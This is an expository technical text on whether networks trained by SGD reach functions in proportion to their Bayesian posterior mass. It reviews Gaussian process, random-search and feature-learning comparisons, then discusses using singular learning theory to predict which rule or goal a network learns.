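The posterior in this experiment is simpler than the one in the free energy formula. The prior is the probability that random weights produce each function, and the posterior is found by removing the functions that get a training image wrong and rescaling the rest. The remaining functions all fit the data, so their ranking depends only on the prior. To estimate the posterior probabilities, Mingard and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, which describes a network with infinitely wide layers. For squared error, they drew a million samples from the Gaussian process's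 posterior, using a Gaussian likelihood instead of excluding every function that makes a training error. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, they needed a further approximation, which they applied to the functions that training had found.

With squared error, the distribution of functions found by SGD was close to the posterior. Networks trained by SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and samples from the posterior misclassified 1.61%. The same few tens of functions held 90% of the probability in each distribution. The functions that appeared in both samples held 97.7% of the SGD probability and 99.96% of the posterior probability. For the most probable functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten.

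Much of this agreement may simply reflect which images are hard to classify. The researchers found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of the probabilities of its 100 labels. Two methods that have trouble with the same images will therefore agree on hundreds of functions. Many unrelated classifiers would probably have trouble with the same badly written digits.

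A factor of ten is small compared with the differences between functions' posterior probabilities, which span hundreds of orders of magnitude. But it is large for predicting how often runs reach a particular solution, because a solution with 10% of the posterior could appear in 1% of runs or in nearly all of them. Chance can't explain the differences, because with a million runs the gap of 0.27 percentage points in average error is more than a hundred times its standard error. Some of the gap may come from treating the networks as infinitely wide.

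### Where the frequencies differ from the posterior

Training settings change the frequencies, although the posterior doesn't depend on those settings. Mingard and colleagues trained the same architecture with Adam, a common variant of SGD, and cross-entropy loss. The average test error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size rose from 32 to 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at a batch size of 512 lowered the error to 2.14%, close to the 2.20% for batches of 128 at the original rate. These two settings have the same ratio of batch size to learning rate, which determines the effective sample size in the simplest theory of batch noise. With squared error, however, larger batches reduced the test error, so we can't predict from this ratio alone which way the frequencies will move.

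Methods with similar average errors can also produce different functions. The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its average error on the same task was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process. But ten million samples from it did not include functions that together made up about 34% of the SGD probability and 22% of the posterior probability.

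The agreement was much weaker when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. On a test set of 50 images, trained networks made 6.7 errors on average, while posterior samples made 2.9. The functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the training probability, so about three quarters of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. Part of the difference may arise because every training run had to fit all the wrong labels, while posterior samples can miss some under a Gaussian likelihood.

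Mingard and colleagues' explanation for the usual agreement between SGD and the posterior doesn't require batch noise to turn SGD into a sampler. They compare the volume of weights that express a function with the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If two functions' volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, training will usually reach the one with the larger volume from more starting points too. They liken this to evolution, which tends to find the RNA structures that the most genetic sequences produce.

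This explanation applies to runs that stop as soon as they fit the data, long before reaching any stationary distribution. It also predicts the weaker agreement with random labels, because random labels made the differences in volume smaller. But it doesn't help much in predicting which of two solutions a run will reach if they have 90% and 10% of the mass, because other influences on training can outweigh a factor of nine.

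The test images in these experiments came from the same sources as the training images. Two networks that give the same labels to 100 ordinary digits therefore count as one function, even if they label distorted digits differently. In the gridworld, a test set with the cheese always in the top-left corner would merge "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-left corner" into one function. The comparison would then show whether training and the posterior give the two behaviours the same combined probability, but not whether they divide it between them in the same way.

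A longer test set could separate such solutions, but doubling its length roughly squares the number of runs needed to measure every function. Measuring the split between two known solutions takes far fewer runs. If 10% of runs learn solution B, 1,000 runs would be enough to estimate that share with a standard error of about one percentage point.

### Random search for weights that fit

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradient descent. They drew complete sets of weights at random until one classified every training example correctly. This "guess and check" procedure samples exactly from a posterior that has a uniform prior and treats all perfect fits alike, so it doesn't require a Gaussian process. On small training sets, they found test accuracy comparable to that of SGD and concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly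 on the optimiser.

The result supports the volume hypothesis, that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill much more volume than those that don't. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* notes that this hypothesis makes similar predictions to the idea that SGD samples the posterior, because the distribution of starting weights serves as the prior.

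Random search works only on tiny training sets. With two classes, a guess that has an even chance of getting each example right will fit 16 examples about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 examples about once in four billion.

Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison between SGD and random search in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and traced the match in test accuracy to an unusual choice of starting weights. They collected 2,000 small convolutional networks from each method that all classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 correctly. When they drew every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and random search 82.8%. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of random search hardly changed.

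Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already low when a network first classifies all 16 images correctly. The gradient is then tiny, so SGD almost stops at one of the first fits it finds. With smaller weights, training continues and moves the boundary between the classes further from the training images. Random search doesn't depend on the weights' scale, because multiplying a layer of these ReLU networks by a positive number doesn't change which class has the larger output.

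Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by random search. These networks already fit the training images, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them, and the results then looked like those of ordinary SGD. If SGD had been sampling evenly from the weights that fit the training images, the extra training would not have changed their average test accuracy.

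However, the experiment doesn't rule out every posterior. Guess and check ignores how confidently a network fits each example, while a posterior based on cross-entropy takes this into account. If one perfect fit has an average loss of 0.1 and another has 0.6, 16 examples favour the first by a factor of about 3,000. Some of SGD's advantage could therefore come from the loss function rather than the path training takes.

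The stopping rule also helps reconcile the two sets of results. Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training at the first perfect fit, before later steps could move the network far from it. They also trained some networks for 64 further epochs with another optimiser and still found a strong correlation, so early stopping can't be the whole explanation.

### Width, depth and more data

Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved the test accuracy of SGD but barely changed that of random search. The probability that random weights fit the data also stayed the same, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Adding layers made random search worse and left SGD either unchanged or worse, which suggests that the architecture caused the decline. They used at most a few dozen training examples and don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

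Width also matters in theory. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies networks built as products of matrices and proves that the volume hypothesis fails when they are wide compared with their depth. For example, if two random matrices have a large inner dimension, the entries of their product are nearly independent, so matching some entries by chance gives almost no information about the others. Gradient descent from small weights can do better because it favours products of low rank.

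The Gaussian process results show that not every wide network fails this way. An infinitely wide ReLU network gives similar outputs for similar images, so fitting some images provides information about others.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) extended the comparison to larger training sets. It used networks with binary weights and a sampling method, Replica Exchange Wang–Landau, that estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, including combinations too rare for random guessing to find. In several architectures and data sets, the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier studies with different amounts of data reached opposite conclusions.

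Mingard and colleagues saw a related trend, in which the correlation between training and the posterior grew stronger as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. But a shrinking gap in test accuracy is weaker evidence than matching frequencies, because the gap has to close if both methods approach 100%, even if they learn different rules that happen to agree on the test images.

Volume also helps to explain why some bad solutions never appear. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that networks trained on a data set plus extra examples with wrong labels fitted the original data but generalised poorly, and that their minima had much smaller volumes than those from ordinary training. This is good evidence about solutions deliberately made bad, but a shortcut that works throughout the training data may have at least as much volume as the intended rule.

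### Posteriors in networks that learn features

The infinitely wide networks that the Gaussian process describes don't learn features, meaning the distribution of their hidden weights stays the same as in the prior. The phases in the toy model of superposition differ in their hidden weights, so the million-run comparison provides little evidence about phases that represent the data in different ways.

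In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) compared finite networks with approximate theories of their posterior. The networks had one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and learned a parity rule that depends on only a few of the inputs. At a certain number of examples, the networks abruptly began to pick out the relevant inputs, whereas the infinite-width theory predicted smooth improvement.

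A theory that replaces the interactions between units with an average predicted roughly when this change would happen, but it greatly underestimated how well the networks generalised afterwards. Göring and colleagues attribute the error to units that begin slightly better aligned with the relevant inputs, receive larger updates and improve further, while the others stay small. When the researchers made the prior variance of each input's weights adjustable in the theory, its predictions matched the networks closely.

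The networks in this study were trained with SGLD, which is designed to sample the posterior. Their agreement with the improved theory shows that the theory describes that posterior well, but it doesn't test ordinary SGD. The failure of the simpler theories still shows that a mismatch between trained networks and a calculated posterior can come from the calculation.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* compares a theory of this kind with ordinary training. The task is to copy the previous token at every position in a sequence, which is the first step of the circuit that language models use to continue repeated sequences. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues reduce the posterior over attention patterns to two numbers, the strength of uniform attention and the strength of attention to the previous token. In the limit they study, the posterior concentrates on a single pattern, so nearly every run should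 end with that pattern.

For standard softmax attention, the theory predicts a jump from uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences. The researchers trained ten networks with Adam at each of 14 training set sizes, and every run reached the predicted pattern. Ten successes out of ten at one size are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, but the same result at all 14 sizes makes frequent failure unlikely.

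The results were different for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step. All the stuck runs that the researchers discarded used linear attention. They kept the runs that reached the lowest loss, regardless of whether the attention pattern fitted the prediction. These runs confirm the predicted pattern, but the full set does not have the frequencies that the posterior predicts.

The SGLD runs can't fill this gap, because they started from Adam's solutions. A sampler's output stops depending on its starting point only if it runs long enough to cross between minima.

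A comparison in weight space by Hennick and De Baerdemacker also showed agreement only after they applied a correction that they had tuned to the SGD results.

### Two solutions with 90% and 10% of the mass

Suppose solutions A and B have equal training loss and hold 90% and 10% of the posterior. They agree on all inputs like the training data and always disagree on another kind of input. The Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior, so on each input of this second kind it gives A's answer a probability of 90% and B's answer 10%. But a single trained network that has learned B gives B's answer on all of them.

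The number of errors can therefore vary much more than the average suggests. Suppose A's answers are correct and there are 100 unusual inputs. If we drew a new network from the posterior for every input, we would expect about 10 errors, with a standard deviation of 3. If we drew one network and used it for every input, it would make either no errors or 100, although the average over many such draws would still be 10. Using a thousand copies of that network would not bring the error rate to 10%, because all the copies follow the same solution.

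If each training run reaches B with probability 0.1, matching B's posterior mass, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 runs reaches B is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. This probability could be very different if runs reached B at another rate.

| How often runs end in B | Probability that 20 runs include B |
|---|---|
| 10% of independent runs | 0.88 |
| 1% of independent runs | 0.18 |
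| 50% of independent runs | More than 0.999 |
| Shared starting weights decide, with a 10% chance of B | 0.10 |
| The chosen starting weights always lead to A | 0 |
| The chosen starting weights always lead to B | 1 |

Agreement within a factor of ten, as in the MNIST experiment, would fit any of the first three rows. The fourth row could describe 20 fine-tuning runs from one pretrained network. If pretraining has already determined whether the network uses A or B, all 20 runs will use the same solution, and repeating the fine-tuning provides no new information about the other one.

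The solution a network reaches can also depend on when training stops. Some transformers behaved like ridge regression before they specialised, and mice in the gridworld went to the corner before they learned to follow the cheese. In such cases, the share of runs in the earlier solution can fall from all to none during training.

Twenty runs without B are weak evidence that B is rare. If each independent run had a nearly 14% chance of reaching B, B would still be absent from all 20 about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a solution at least once, we would need 29 runs if each run has a 10% chance of reaching it, and 299 if each has a 1% chance.

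If A and B are the only possibilities, testing a trained network on one input where they disagree shows which one it has learned. Such an input is hard to find when nobody knows what B is.

### When the posterior average does worse

The posterior average can also perform worse than a single network, even though it hedges between solutions. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means the inputs change between training and testing while the correct answer for each input stays the same.

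They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the family of samplers that includes NUTS, and averaged the predictions of the sampled networks. They compared this average with a single network trained to maximise the posterior density, a method similar to ordinary training with weight decay. On strongly pixelated images from a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the average classified 44% correctly and the single network classified 69% correctly.

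Izmailov and colleagues trace the problem to directions in which the training inputs never vary. In MNIST, for example, some pixels near the edge are black in every training image. The weights attached to those pixels have no effect on the training loss, so they stay as random under the posterior as they were under the prior. Any noise in those pixels at test time is multiplied by these random weights.

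For example, suppose a network has one output, 100 pixels were always zero in training, and the weights on those pixels have a prior standard deviation of 1. If the test images contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in these pixels, each posterior sample adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 to the output. When the remaining pixels give log-odds of 4 in favour of the correct class, a probability of 98%, a single sample picks the wrong class about 21% of the time. Averaging over the posterior lowers the probability of the correct class to about 77%.

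In this example the average still favours the correct class, because positive and negative contributions balance. In a deeper network these contributions pass through ReLU units, which remove negative values, so they may not balance and the average can be wrong too.

In ordinary training, by contrast, the same weights have zero gradient on every training example, like the spare bias of the 5-gon. Weight decay shrinks them to zero, so the noise has no effect. Without weight decay, they keep their starting values. If these have a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise changes the output by only about 0.25. In this case, the trained network's behaviour on noisy images depends on the scale of its starting weights, which has no effect on the posterior.

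Izmailov and colleagues proposed priors that give less variance to weights in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, which improved robustness to many kinds of distribution shift. The training data hadn't changed, so the gain came from the prior. A prior can strongly influence predictions on unusual inputs even when it hardly affects predictions on ordinary ones.

Individual networks can also disagree under such a shift, as the six speech recognition models did. That study had no posterior for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether run frequencies match posterior masses off distribution.

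### The dispute over predicting learned goals

Some researchers hope to use the free energy ranking to predict which rule or goal a network will learn. Pepin Lehalleur, Murfet and colleagues argue for this programme in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in different ways, and so generalise differently. Standard tests can miss such differences. They conclude that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, needs a theory of how training data shape a network's internal structure.

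Singular learning theory is the proposed starting point. If researchers could calculate the free energies of an intended rule and a shortcut, they could look for training data that make the intended rule rank first. Even a probabilistic prediction would be useful, because they could change the data before an expensive training run.

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the million-run comparison, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the free energy formula doesn't explain why the functions that neural networks favour are the ones that work on real tasks. The formula would apply equally to a model whose most degenerate solutions generalise badly. Skalse thinks the important fact to explain is that random weights in neural networks tend to produce simple functions.

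Lau and colleagues concede part of this with their lookup-table example, in which a complicated function has a low λ.

Skalse's objection is a convincing criticism of explanations of generalisation, but it matters less for predicting which of two known solutions a particular network will learn. That prediction depends on knowing both solutions, calculating their free energies for the actual architecture, and showing that training follows the ranking. The solution with low λ doesn't have to be correct, or simple in the everyday sense.

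The calculation would have to be very precise for solutions with similar masses. At 10,000 examples, an error of 0.5 in the difference between two λ values can turn a 90% share into about 8%. In the toy model of superposition, which has 18 weights, the estimates for the 5-gon and the 6-gon had a combined standard deviation of about 1.0. An error of that size changes the odds by a factor of about 13,000. Estimates for large networks would need to be more accurate than these, and the constant terms would need similar accuracy.

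Large differences in free energy are easier to detect, and the MNIST results suggest that training often ends at the solution with lower free energy. But a large difference doesn't guarantee this. Some runs of the toy model stopped at the 4-gon, which has far less mass than the 6-gon. That network was tiny and its starting point was unusual, but size alone doesn't prevent the problem. Some runs of the linear attention networks, whose internal representations had 10,000 dimensions, also stopped at the wrong minimum.

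Murfet thinks the ranking should work best for solutions close together in weight space, so the claim could be narrowed to networks that are about to learn one of two nearby rules, rather than covering every rule that fits the data. Researchers could test this narrower claim in the gridworld. With the cheese always in the corner, they could save a network before it has learned either rule, estimate the free energies of the two nearby solutions, and continue training several hundred copies with different random episodes. They could then move the cheese to see which rule each copy had learned, and repeat the experiment from different saved networks to see how far the starting point determines the result.
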